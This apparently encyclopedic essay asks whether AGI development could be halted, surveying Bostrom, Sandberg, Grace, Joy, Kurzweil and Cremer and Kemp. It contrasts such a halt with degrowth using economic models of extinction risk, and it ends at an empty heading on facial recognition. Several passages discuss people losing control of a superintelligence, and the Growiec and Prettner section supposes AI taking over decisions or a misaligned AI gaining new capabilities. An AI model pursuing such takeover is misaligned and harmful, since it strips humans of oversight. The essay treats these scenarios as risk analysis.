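# Can a single technology such as AGI be stopped, and how would that differ from degrowth?

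## What it means to stop a technology, and why many think it cannot be done

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, though definitions vary. Many people who worry about AGI worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually all fields. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt the development of one or the other because they fear that people would lose control of such a system and die as a result. Critics often object that nobody can stop a technology, and that only an opponent of growth and progress would want to.

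The claim that nobody can stop a technology is about whether a halt is feasible, not whether it would be a good idea. Whether the claim holds also depends heavily on what "stop" means.

### Stages and forms of a stop

A government, a funder or a profession can step in at any of four stages. Research is finding out whether something is possible and how. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms agreed among themselves to hold off on some experiments. Development turns findings into a working product or weapon, and the United States stopped at this stage when it gave up developing biological weapons. Deployment brings the product to market or into service, and the European Union restricts genetically modified crops at this stage. Use is whatever people then do with the product. A 1995 United Nations protocol forbids its parties to use laser weapons designed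 to blind people but leaves them free to use lasers for nearly everything else. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, counts it among the more successful bans.

A stop can take several forms. A pause, or moratorium, ends on a set date or when some condition is met. The DNA researchers lifted theirs once they had agreed on safety rules. A ban, such as the laser protocol, has no planned end. A phase-out reduces existing use on a schedule, and governments used one to get rid of most of the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer. A government can also withdraw its funding. In 1996 the US Congress cut off federal funds for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg recounts that private funders carried on, some states provided their own money to keep researchers from moving abroad, and the field survived.

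People who want to stop superintelligence mostly want to stop the development of more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, would end that work but let people keep the chatbots they already have (*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

### The completion conjecture

The most careful statement of inevitability is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom proposes that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

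He compares research effort to sand poured into a large box whose volume is the space of possible capabilities. Where people pour the sand determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the box fills. Neglecting one line of research only delays it, because better instruments and understanding from elsewhere eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Applied to AGI, this would mean that even if every government cut off the field, progress in chips and statistics would keep making AGI cheaper to build until somebody built it.

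Bostrom's conjecture supports opponents of an AGI ban less than it seems to. Its condition concerns science and technology as a whole, and Bostrom allows that a reader might accept the conjecture and still think that development will stop. A world that banned only AGI would still meet the condition, since chemists and chip designers would go on working, so the conjecture does imply that AGI would arrive anyway. But Bostrom also names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A lasting ban on AGI would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail assumes the point in dispute.

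The conjecture also gives no dates, so a stop that held for fifty years would be consistent with it, and a delay of that length could be all that a pause is meant to achieve. Bostrom notes that a civilisation which obtains a capability need not use it.

Sandberg concedes that the conjecture is false if read strictly. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while the resources within anyone's reach are finite, so there must be quite simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this uninteresting and cares instead about whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability that someone in it wanted, even if only one person or a small group wanted it.

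Sandberg also supports the conjecture with an effect called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that *n* actors could each release a dangerous technology, that all of them mean well, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the release to be a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, the chance is 64% for twenty actors and over 99% for a hundred. The formula assumes that the actors neither coordinate nor pool what they know, and Sandberg uses it to argue for better institutions. It also implies that a stop would have to limit *n*, the number of actors able to build the technology. Governments have kept that number small for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large plants.

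### The argument from competition

The argument from competition supplies the account of motive that Bostrom's conjecture lacks. A state that declines a powerful technology risks defeat by a state that adopts it, and a company that declines one loses its market. Over time the adopters win, so technologies that give a strong strategic advantage get built whether or not anybody likes the result. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) discuss this view as "military-economic adaptationism". They reject it as a general law but consider it more sophisticated than plain technological determinism, which holds that technology follows a largely fixed path that societies cannot choose to leave.

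Some work in political science supports this view. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion by other states. But they study adoption, mostly of technology invented abroad, rather than the invention of something nobody yet has. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) write that the deepest military changes arguably come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which are used across most of the economy. If AI is one of these, there is both military and commercial pressure to develop it.

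The argument does assume that the winner of the race gets to enjoy the prize. Katja Grace, who works on forecasting AI, questioned this with some very simple games. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, has two players choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's whole stock, worth ten. In the second game any building destroys everything both players own. In the third it does so with a probability of one half, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. Here is what one player receives:

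| | Arms race | Building is certain ruin | Even chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You alone build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. If building means certain ruin, each side does better by holding back no matter what the other does. If the chance of ruin is 50%, each side does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each expects it of the other.

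Whether building is the better choice under these payoffs depends on the chance of ruin, *p*. Building against a rival who holds back brings 9 − 20*p*, which beats holding back only while *p* is below 45%. Building against a rival who builds brings −1 − 10*p*, against −10 for holding back, so it is the better choice until *p* reaches 90%. Grace says she made up the payoffs, so these percentages are not estimates for the real world. But in the real world too, players have reason to race only if they think the danger is small enough. An optimistic government facing a pessimistic one will build, and the pessimistic one may then have reason to build too. Much therefore depends, in the game and in the rivalry between the United States and China, on what each side believes about the danger and whether it can see what the other is doing.

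Grace also built a slightly more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one run, unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of your safety work carries over to the rival's system. Your best move is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because you bring the rival halfway to full safety. Grace acknowledges that the rival may ignore your research, and she concludes only that it isn't obvious whether a player in this situation should go faster or slower.

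Her other complaint is that people treat any pressure that isn't zero as if it were infinite, so they count a regulation as worthless if it fails to catch every project. In practice, economic forces are often weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

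Cremer and Kemp use older examples to argue against the idea that competition selects the best technology. People used glass and steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired engines, but factory owners adopted the engines because they could put them in cities, near a large and desperate workforce. These examples are decent evidence that the timing and choice of technologies are less fixed than determinists suppose. They do little to counter Bostrom, because he agrees that timing can vary and because people did eventually put the steam engine to practical use.

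### Relinquishment

The best-known call to give up whole technologies came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, above all because their products might replicate themselves. He considered and rejected two other responses. Humans could scatter into space, but that would leave most people behind, and the dangers might well follow those who left. They could also build defensive shields, but he thought these would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He therefore proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

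Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons on its own, without preconditions. By his account, it did so because the weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy. A country that developed them first would therefore be arming its enemies. This reasoning doesn't depend on trusting anyone else, which is unusual in arms control, and some people now reason about advanced AI in a similar way.

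He did not think enforcement would be simple. Ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and people can copy them freely. He wrote that verification gets harder in proportion to the difficulty of telling the forbidden activity from a legitimate one. Nuclear work had divided reasonably well into civilian and military parts, and nuclear tests leave radioactivity that instruments can detect. His three technologies were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to enter private firms and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

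The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had first alerted Joy to these dangers, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, and that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. Nanotechnology had no central project that anyone could shut down, because it was the outcome of miniaturisation across all of industry, pursued by many projects with different aims. Yet Kurzweil endorsed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, for instance a rule that engineers should never build nanomachines able to replicate in a natural environment. He said that he and Joy disagreed about the granularity of relinquishment.

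For AGI too, the problem seems to be whether a ban can be fine-grained or must stop a broad field. If superintelligence is a separate project run in a few enormous data centres, a ban on it is fine-grained and Kurzweil's objection mostly doesn't apply. If ordinary improvements in AI lead to superintelligence, stopping it means stopping a broad field, and his objection applies.

Two decades later, Cremer and Kemp asked why so few people were asking how to stop dangerous technologies. The leading writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) thought most of the danger would come from future technologies. Yet they dismissed stopping as infeasible or undesirable, and recommended research on safe AGI over delays or moratoria. Cremer and Kemp call this technological determinism, and ask whether it describes how technology develops or reflects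 what these writers want. Their evidence for the second is that writers in the same field are less reluctant to stop risky research on pathogens. Unlike experiments that make viruses more transmissible, advanced AI is central to the future that many of these writers hope for.

The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a technology can be stopped. Virus experiments have few customers and AI has many, so the experiments could be easier to stop regardless of what anyone hopes for. Cremer and Kemp say they have yet to see a convincing argument for such a difference, and they are surely right that anyone who believes in it should supply one.

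### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

Those writers proposed differential technological development instead of a ban. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes the principle as holding back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can reliably tell years ahead which unbuilt technologies will be the risky ones. They add that even with such foresight, it is unclear why precisely slowing some interlinked technologies and speeding up others across the world should be easier than an outright ban.

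Sandberg's chapter helps explain why speeding up protective technologies may be easier than stopping dangerous ones. One capable actor can break a ban, but one funder can also be enough to create a protective technology, so the logic of the unilateralist's curse works in its favor. Scientists fight cuts to their field but welcome new grants. People who disagree about whether a technology is good on balance often agree about what would make it safer. Deliberate acceleration has also worked for solar power. After decades of support, the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, and solar power now competes with the fossil fuels it was meant to replace.

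But these advantages come only from speeding some technologies up. Slowing others down needs the same compliance as a ban, and somebody must also decide which ones to slow. Sandberg acknowledges that the foresight this requires can fail. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. He thinks that people can still judge the clear cases, such as solar power or a long-lived poison, but that the method works worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are too mixed to foresee. Although this makes the method hard to apply to AGI, Sandberg still does so. Given how much people want AI, he considers work on its safety the most plausible way of avoiding the danger.

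The two approaches can be combined. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) includes delaying or halting a risky technology among the approach's tools. A ban on one kind of AI, with generous funding for research on controlling the other kinds, would be an example.

### What the record of restraint can show

Possible cases of restraint, meaning decisions not to develop or deploy a technology that people could have pursued, are easy to find. If determinism were true, they should be rare. States have considered or begun 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, or "death dust", even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never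 built. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early version of an internet. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, closed a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

Other technologies were delayed for a long time without anyone planning it. The flying shuttle appeared in 1733, although looms that could have used one had existed for about five thousand years. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

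Grace lists technologies she thinks are valuable but have been drastically slowed by caution or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. Her most painful example is the strep A vaccine. She says the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of it from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

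Any such list is probably too short. People remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed to prevent them, while a shelved proposal becomes a footnote or leaves no public record. And once a state has passed over a technology, people tend to conclude that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it, so they don't count it as restraint.

However, the same lists can overcount, because many abandoned technologies were simply unpromising. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Military weather modification, which a 1977 treaty forbids, was limited and unreliable when the United States tried it over Vietnam. Grace counts human cloning as an economically valuable technology that countries have left alone without any explicit agreement, while Sandberg thinks the bans on it held simply because hardly anyone wanted it. He also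 doubts some of the famous old cases, such as the supposed Ottoman ban on printing, for which he finds little evidence.

The two errors skew a tally of cases in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger, so the tally proves little. It is more useful to study cases in which people at the time expected the technology to work and be useful but held back anyway. Some such cases exist, which refutes the claim that nobody ever stops a useful technology, but they fall well short of showing that governments could stop AGI. A single country or agency held back more easily when a working system was a distant and uncertain prospect with nothing to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled the whole effort, or when the public disliked the idea. AI fits these conditions poorly. Companies sell each model while developing the next, many firms and several governments do the work,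 and public aversion was mild, at least into the early 2020s.

Sandberg finds a similar pattern. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or has an obvious use, when few people want it, and when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply in secret, when the rewards are high, and when many parties have a say. Bans stop open research and commerce more easily than they stop the technology itself, because scientists need funding and reputation and firms fear lawsuits. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

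A case of restraint is therefore useful as evidence about AGI only if one knows certain things about it:

- What exactly did people stop, at which stage, and how much of the surrounding field went on?
- Who stopped it, and why? A state that drops a weapon because it costs too much has shown nothing about its willingness to give up one that works.
- What could an evader have gained, and could the evader have hidden it? Joy's test applies here: how much does the forbidden work look like permitted work?
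- Was there a substitute that gave people most of what they wanted?
- How long did the stop hold? If it ended, did it end as planned, or because somebody broke it?
- What did it cost, including the cost to people who would have benefited and never knew it?

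## How stopping one technology differs from degrowth

Degrowth is a planned reduction in the energy and materials that rich economies use, carried out in a way that reduces inequality. Its supporters accept that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, may fall as a result. People who want to halt AGI often hear that they really want degrowth. A few do want both, but a government could adopt either policy without the other, and a good argument for one often doesn't support the other.

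### What degrowth's authors want

The anthropologist Jason Hickel defines degrowth as a planned reduction of energy and resource use that brings the economy back into balance with the living world while reducing inequality and improving well-being. The target is throughput, the energy and materials that an economy takes in and later discards. Hickel treats lower GDP as a likely side effect and distinguishes degrowth from a recession, in which output falls without anyone planning it and the poor usually suffer most. The reduction applies to rich countries, while poor countries would keep growing where they need to.

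*Degrowth can work*, a 2022 article in *Nature* by Hickel and colleagues including the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, sets out the main policies. Governments would shrink industries that do great damage or meet no pressing need, such as fossil fuels, mass-produced meat, fast fashion, advertising and aviation. They would also improve public services, guarantee jobs, shorten working hours and cancel debts that poor countries cannot pay. Much of this is ordinary left-wing policy. Degrowth differs in its belief that rich countries cannot cut their environmental damage fast enough while their economies keep growing.

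The evidence for that belief is disputed. Jefim Vogel and Hickel (2023) calculated that eleven rich countries that had cut carbon emissions while their economies grew would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95% at the rates they had achieved. Supporters of "green growth" can reply that those rates could rise, since clean energy has become much cheaper and most governments have barely tried stronger policies.

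The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, writes that degrowth's supporters hold diverse views on technology. They agree that physical growth cannot continue forever and that GDP growth is not always desirable. Some distrust all large technical systems, while others want much more research on solar panels and wind turbines, which could help an economy run on fewer resources. Pueyo allows that GDP might keep rising without more throughput, for example through trade in online services, but he doubts that this would do people much good.

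In the most systematic criticism of degrowth research, Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh (2024) reviewed 561 studies and judged that almost 90% offered opinion rather than analysis. Few studies used data, and fewer used formal models. Those with data often relied on small samples or unusual local cases. Most of the handful that examined public support, including the most solid ones, concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible.

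*Post-growth*, a later review by Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025), gives a more favourable picture. It covers work from neighbouring fields, including macroeconomic models that test how a government could manage without growth and research on why welfare systems depend on growth. This answers part of the criticism. Models can show that, on certain assumptions, an economy can stop growing without mass unemployment, but not that voters would choose such an economy. The review lists the politics of the transition among the open questions.

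Harsher critics believe that degrowth would inevitably do enormous harm to people, because a sustainable economy without growth would need billions fewer people or a return to pre-industrial incomes. One such critic pointed out that an equal share of the world's present income would be below the US poverty line. This is true at market exchange rates, but it exaggerates how poor people would be, since money buys more in poor countries. The criticism also doesn't apply to Hickel and Kallis's position, because they do not propose to freeze the incomes of the poor. Still, no country has ever carried out degrowth as they describe it, so neither they nor their critics can claim to know how much harm it would do.

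### An argument over one paper

Cremer and Kemp's critique of research on human extinction, published at the end of 2021, set off an online argument about this confusion. One reader complained that the paper covered too much ground and included arguments for degrowth. A second asked where, since it never mentions economic growth. A third agreed that it doesn't, but pointed to Cremer and Kemp's remark that a future without industry need not seem abhorrent to people who care about freedom, equality or virtue. This reader found such a future abhorrent because nearly half of all children would die in it, and thought it reasonable to read them as advocates of degrowth.

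The second reader accepted the point about the remark but thought the rest of the paper was about stopping particular technologies, such as AGI. Many local governments had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. They did so to protect civil liberties, not to shrink the economy.

The first reader's interpretation has little support in the text. Cremer and Kemp do not propose cutting output, energy or materials, or using any of the instruments that Hickel and Kallis list. The alternatives Cremer and Kemp mention for AI are surveys of citizens, moratoria and transparency measures. They also want some technology to go ahead, and see no reason why people could not develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes "without indulging in the entire range of dangerous inventions".

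The second reader was closer, though the paper considers giving up more than a few specific technologies. Cremer and Kemp complain that other writers dismiss the option of giving up "many technologies". They also respond to the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that natural risks would eventually destroy humanity if it stopped developing technology altogether. They say they have seen no convincing analysis showing that people could not protect themselves with current technologies and redirected resources. So they consider a general halt and treat it as survivable, although they don't recommend one.

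The remark about industrialisation comes from a passage on how to define an existential catastrophe. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which sounds neutral about values, yet he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as such a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that this depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. They are objecting to a definition and do not propose to undo industrialisation. But the third reader was right that the example is a bad one. People who care about equality or freedom also care whether their children live, and it's hard to see which widely held values would make pre-industrial child mortality acceptable.

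Even if Cremer and Kemp had wanted to undo industrialisation, they wouldn't have been supporting degrowth as Hickel and Kallis use the term, since Hickel and Kallis want more public health care and better public transport. The third reader failed to distinguish between stopping some technologies, shrinking the throughput of rich countries, and abandoning industry.

### The two programmes compared

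| | Halting one technology | Degrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One line of development or one use, such as superintelligence | The total energy and material use of rich economies |
| Reason | A danger or wrong particular to that technology | Ecological limits, inequality and doubt that growth still improves lives |
| Instrument | A ban, a moratorium, a licence or the withdrawal of funds | Smaller industries, shorter hours, redistribution and public services |
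| Effect on output | The economy loses what the technology would have added; the rest can grow | Output in rich countries stops growing or falls |
| Test of success | Nobody builds the thing, or nobody uses it in the forbidden way | Throughput falls to a sustainable level and people live at least as well |

The last row shows the clearest difference between the two. If a country bans superintelligence and then has a boom in housing, steel and air travel, its ban has succeeded, but the country has failed badly by the standards of degrowth. If a country halves its use of energy and materials while a laboratory there builds a superintelligence in a single efficient data centre, degrowth has succeeded, but people who feared superintelligence are no safer.

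Kurzweil's distinction between broad and fine-grained relinquishment also helps, although it concerns which technologies and fields of knowledge to give up. Degrowth does not fit neatly at the broad end of that scale, because it limits how much people produce and consume, and people could practise it without giving up any knowledge. A halt to AI can fall anywhere on the scale, from a rule against training systems more capable than today's to a rule against machine learning in general.

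Part of the confusion comes from the word "progress". In ordinary speech it means that things are getting better. In arguments about AI, people often use it for any increase in what machines can do, and then say that nobody can, or should, stop progress. This assumes that AGI would make things better, which its opponents deny. If AGI killed everybody, building it would not have been progress in the ordinary sense. People rarely make this mistake about medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration slows the arrival of new drugs by requiring trials, and some economists think it slows them far too much, but hardly anyone concludes that it is against medicine. Calling AGI a "dangerous technology" likewise assumes what its opponents need to show.

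### Where the two overlap

A government that followed Hickel and Kallis would shrink particular industries, and would have to ban particular products to do it. A ban on private jets would be much like any other ban on a technology. Supporters of degrowth and opponents of AGI may also want the same law for different reasons. For example, a moratorium on new data centres appeals to people who worry about electricity and water use as well as to people who worry about AGI.

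Pueyo argues that nobody can deal with superintelligence separately from the growth economy that is producing it. He supports this with a thought experiment in which engineers already know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and governments do little except support markets.

He begins with the economists' claim that firms in competitive markets tend to maximise their growth, which they pay for mostly out of retained earnings. These are roughly what remains of a firm's production after wages, payments to investors, wear on equipment, and taxes. Firms that retain more grow faster and displace the others. This happens through something like natural selection, so nobody has to want it.

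Pueyo then considers what happens to each deduction once machines outperform people at everything that requires much intelligence. Wages fall to the minimum that workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Payments to investors also fall, because a firm owned by nobody, or by other firms, can reinvest the money that its rivals pay to households. Governments that exist to serve markets collect little for anyone else. Firms use resources extremely efficiently, but they use the savings to expand, so the environment still suffers. Eventually, firms buy mainly from one another in order to grow, and the economy expands without serving any human purpose.

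Pueyo takes some hope from the fact that owners and senior managers lose out along with everybody else. Rich people can protect themselves from pollution and scarcity, but he thinks they can't protect themselves from this, so they have a selfish reason to support a different system. He suggests bringing markets under democratic control and scoring firms on their social and environmental performance, with the scores influencing who buys from them and who funds them. The score could include how dangerous a firm's software is. Less competition would also relieve some of the pressure to innovate quickly.

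If Pueyo is right about selection, a halt to AGI that leaves competition unchanged will be under constant strain, because any firm that evades the halt gains an advantage. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to care about how the economy works, but it doesn't follow that a halt requires degrowth. Growing economies already forbid many things that would be profitable, such as child labour and the sale of human organs, and they enforce these laws imperfectly but well enough to matter. The governments in the thought experiment are also far more passive than real ones. Pueyo considers milder versions, in which the state secures people a share of the wealth, and thinks they would be unstable because humans would live as parasites on more capable systems. But he takes this analogy from ecology and offers little evidence that it applies to tax law.

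Timing is also a problem. Pueyo argues that the transformation has to come before a point of no return, which could arrive well before superintelligence. Changing what motivates firms and individuals around the world would surely take decades. Someone who shares his fears and expects AGI soon therefore has reason to try to stop AGI alone now, and to work on the economy at the same time or afterwards. Pueyo does not call for a ban, and he expects that deciding democratically how far AI should go would be hard even in a reformed economy.

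### If AI affects the whole economy

Banning blinding lasers is not degrowth, because the ban barely affects the economy. Stopping AGI could be different, because AGI would be a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and a government that stopped it would give up growth in almost every industry. A critic can fairly say that in this case there is no real distinction between halting one technology and halting growth.

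Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain how much AGI might speed up economic growth. At present machines and workers mostly complement each other, so a firm that doubles its machines without more or better workers soon gains little. Long-run growth therefore depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. If machines could do every economically valuable task better than people, this limit would disappear, because firms can accumulate computers and robots but not human brains. Output could then grow almost as fast as the stock of computing hardware, which has historically grown 20 to 30% a year, about ten times as fast as the world economy.

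These figures depend on assumptions. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other inputs will not limit growth, and they call the prospects for faster or slower growth highly speculative. They also note that general-purpose technologies can lower productivity at first, while firms reorganise around them. Economists who model AI as gradually automating particular tasks get a much smaller acceleration. The large figures come from models in which AI does research or can do all human cognitive work.

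A hypothetical example with a milder figure is enough to test the objection. It starts with an economy whose output is 100 a year and compares three paths over ten years. The rates are only illustrative, because degrowth advocates do not aim at any particular fall in GDP and nobody knows how fast an economy with AGI would grow.

| Hypothetical path | Yearly change | Output in year 10 | Total output over the ten years |
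|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, AGI paused | +2% | 122 | 1,117 |
| Shrinking output | −2% | 82 | 896 |
| Growth driven by AGI | +10% | 259 | 1,753 |

The critic is right that, if AGI works as its supporters hope, pausing it gives up more output than degrowth would take from an ordinary economy. In year 10 the paused economy produces 137 less than the economy with AGI, but only 40 more than the shrinking economy. People who favour a pause ought to admit this, since the lost output would have included medicines and relief from poverty as well as luxuries.

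The pause requires a large sacrifice, but it is not degrowth, because output still rises by 22% and people can go on getting richer every year. Nobody needs to close an airline or persuade voters to accept less than they have. The loss is also much smaller if the pause is temporary than if it is permanent. If the pause ends after ten years and the economy then grows at 10% a year, it reaches 259 about eight years later and stays about eight years behind the economy that never paused.

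The example understates the economic harm of a pause because it leaves out losses to firms and investors who had already spent heavily on chips and data centres in expectation of AGI. But it overstates the harm in another way, by assuming that existing AI adds nothing to the usual 2%. A halt aimed only at more capable systems would still let businesses find uses for the ones they have. How much growth that would preserve is unclear. It depends on whether the law can separate forbidden systems from permitted ones, which is much harder for a general-purpose technology than for blinding lasers.

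### How much extinction risk growth is worth

The third path in the example assumed that AGI does no harm. Whether to give up 10% growth depends on the chance that pursuing it kills everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2024), models this choice.

In its simplest version, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* each year and carries a risk *δ* each year of human extinction. Society uses AI for *T* years and then stops. By then consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀ · exp(*gT*), and the chance that people are still alive to enjoy it is exp(−*δT*). Society chooses *T* so as to make exp(−*δT*) · *u*(*c*) as large as possible, where *u*(*c*) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming *c*:

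*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1−*γ*)

The constant *ū* reflects how much people value being alive at all. The parameter *γ*, which economists call relative risk aversion, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, the logarithm of *c* replaces the fraction.

Another year of AI brings more consumption and some risk of losing everything. It is worth having as long as *u*(*c*) / (*c* · *u*′(*c*)) is below *g*/*δ*, where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The expression on the left is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6, meaning that people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon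 that happens depends very heavily on *γ*:

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then, relative to today | Chance of extinction along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With *γ* at 1, each doubling of consumption is as good as the last, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With *γ* at 2 or 3, people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming richer and have a lot to lose, so they stop using the technology within five years. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below the starting value of 6, and society should not use the technology at all, whatever its *γ*.

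The same utility function also implies a maximum chance of extinction that people should accept, in a single gamble, for unlimited wealth. With *γ* at 2 the maximum is about 14%, and with *γ* at 3 about 8%, because utility has a ceiling and people today are already close to it. With *γ* at 1 there is no ceiling, and they should accept any risk short of certainty. The comparison shows how much of the case for taking large risks depends on one assumption about the value of money to the very rich, although the result for *γ* at 1 seems only to reflect how odd it is to apply logarithmic utility to infinite wealth.

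Jones also considers that AI might cure diseases. If AI lengthens lives, even a highly risk-averse society should tolerate much more danger, because it would be risking lives to save lives, and extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. This is probably the best argument against a long pause. It is stronger than the argument from GDP because a person dying of cancer has much more to gain from AGI than a person who would like a bigger house.

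The 10% and 1% figures are assumptions, and experts disagree enormously about the 1%. The simple model also ignores people not yet born, and counting them would make extinction worse. It assumes society can stop the moment it chooses, so a government could use it to judge whether a halt is desirable, but not whether a halt would last.

The later model by Growiec and Prettner starts from outcomes in which AI takes over the world's main decisions. They expect economic competition to bring this about once machines can do everything better. In the good outcome, AI's goals match human flourishing and the economy grows enormously. In the bad ones, humanity dies out, either at once or later, for instance when a misaligned AI gains a new capability. They ask how much of this risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it.

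At the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction even if the risk were low. If no amount of spending could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all. As in Jones's model, this result reverses only if utility has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

Growiec and Prettner conclude mainly that the world should spend more on safety research, not that it should halt AGI development. Their model also assumes that an AI takeover would be irreversible, so there is no second chance if the first system has the wrong goals. Readers who expect people to stay in charge, or to correct mistakes as they go, will find the choice less stark. But the model also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the danger.

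Jones's society wants as much consumption as it can safely get. It stops because of the risk *δ*, and would never stop if *δ* were zero. None of this reasoning depends on ecological limits or on doubts about the value of growth, so someone can be enthusiastic about growth and still want to halt AGI.

### If degrowth is impossible, why not an AI pause?

Supporters of degrowth complain that many people who worry about AI dismiss degrowth on the grounds that growth is good and nobody could stop it anyway, but are indignant when others say the same about AI. One sympathiser with degrowth, who made this argument online, added that the stakes are comparable, because an ecological collapse caused by continued growth might permanently ruin humanity's prospects even if some people survived.

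The arguments for pausing AI and for degrowth can have the same form without being equally good, because the premises may be true in one case and false in the other. Someone can therefore consistently think that a pause on AI is feasible and desirable and that degrowth is neither, or the reverse. But people who want a pause still have to examine the case for degrowth before they reject it, just as they ask others to examine the case for a pause.

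Pausing AI needs the consent of fewer people at home than degrowth does, but the cooperation of more governments abroad. A pause on the most capable AI would have to bind a fairly small number of companies and their suppliers. Degrowth would affect the work and spending of nearly every household in a rich country, and a government would have to win elections while carrying it out. But a country can get some of the promised benefits of degrowth by acting alone, such as cleaner air from less driving and more free time from a shorter working week. A country that gives up AGI alone gets little protection if another country builds it, and could fall behind economically.

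Only some of the reasons for thinking degrowth is impossible also apply to an AI pause. The argument that voters will never accept falling incomes does not, because incomes could keep rising during a pause. The argument that no country will let its rivals get ahead applies to both, and probably more strongly to the pause.

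## Bans on government use of facial recognition

Since 2019, more than twenty American cities and counties have banned their police, and often all their departments, from using facial recognition. The reader who defended Cremer and Kemp online cited these bans as examples of stopping a technology without shrinking the economy. They are good examples of that, but nearly all of them restrict only certain public bodies' use of the software, which others still build and sell.

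### How face matching works

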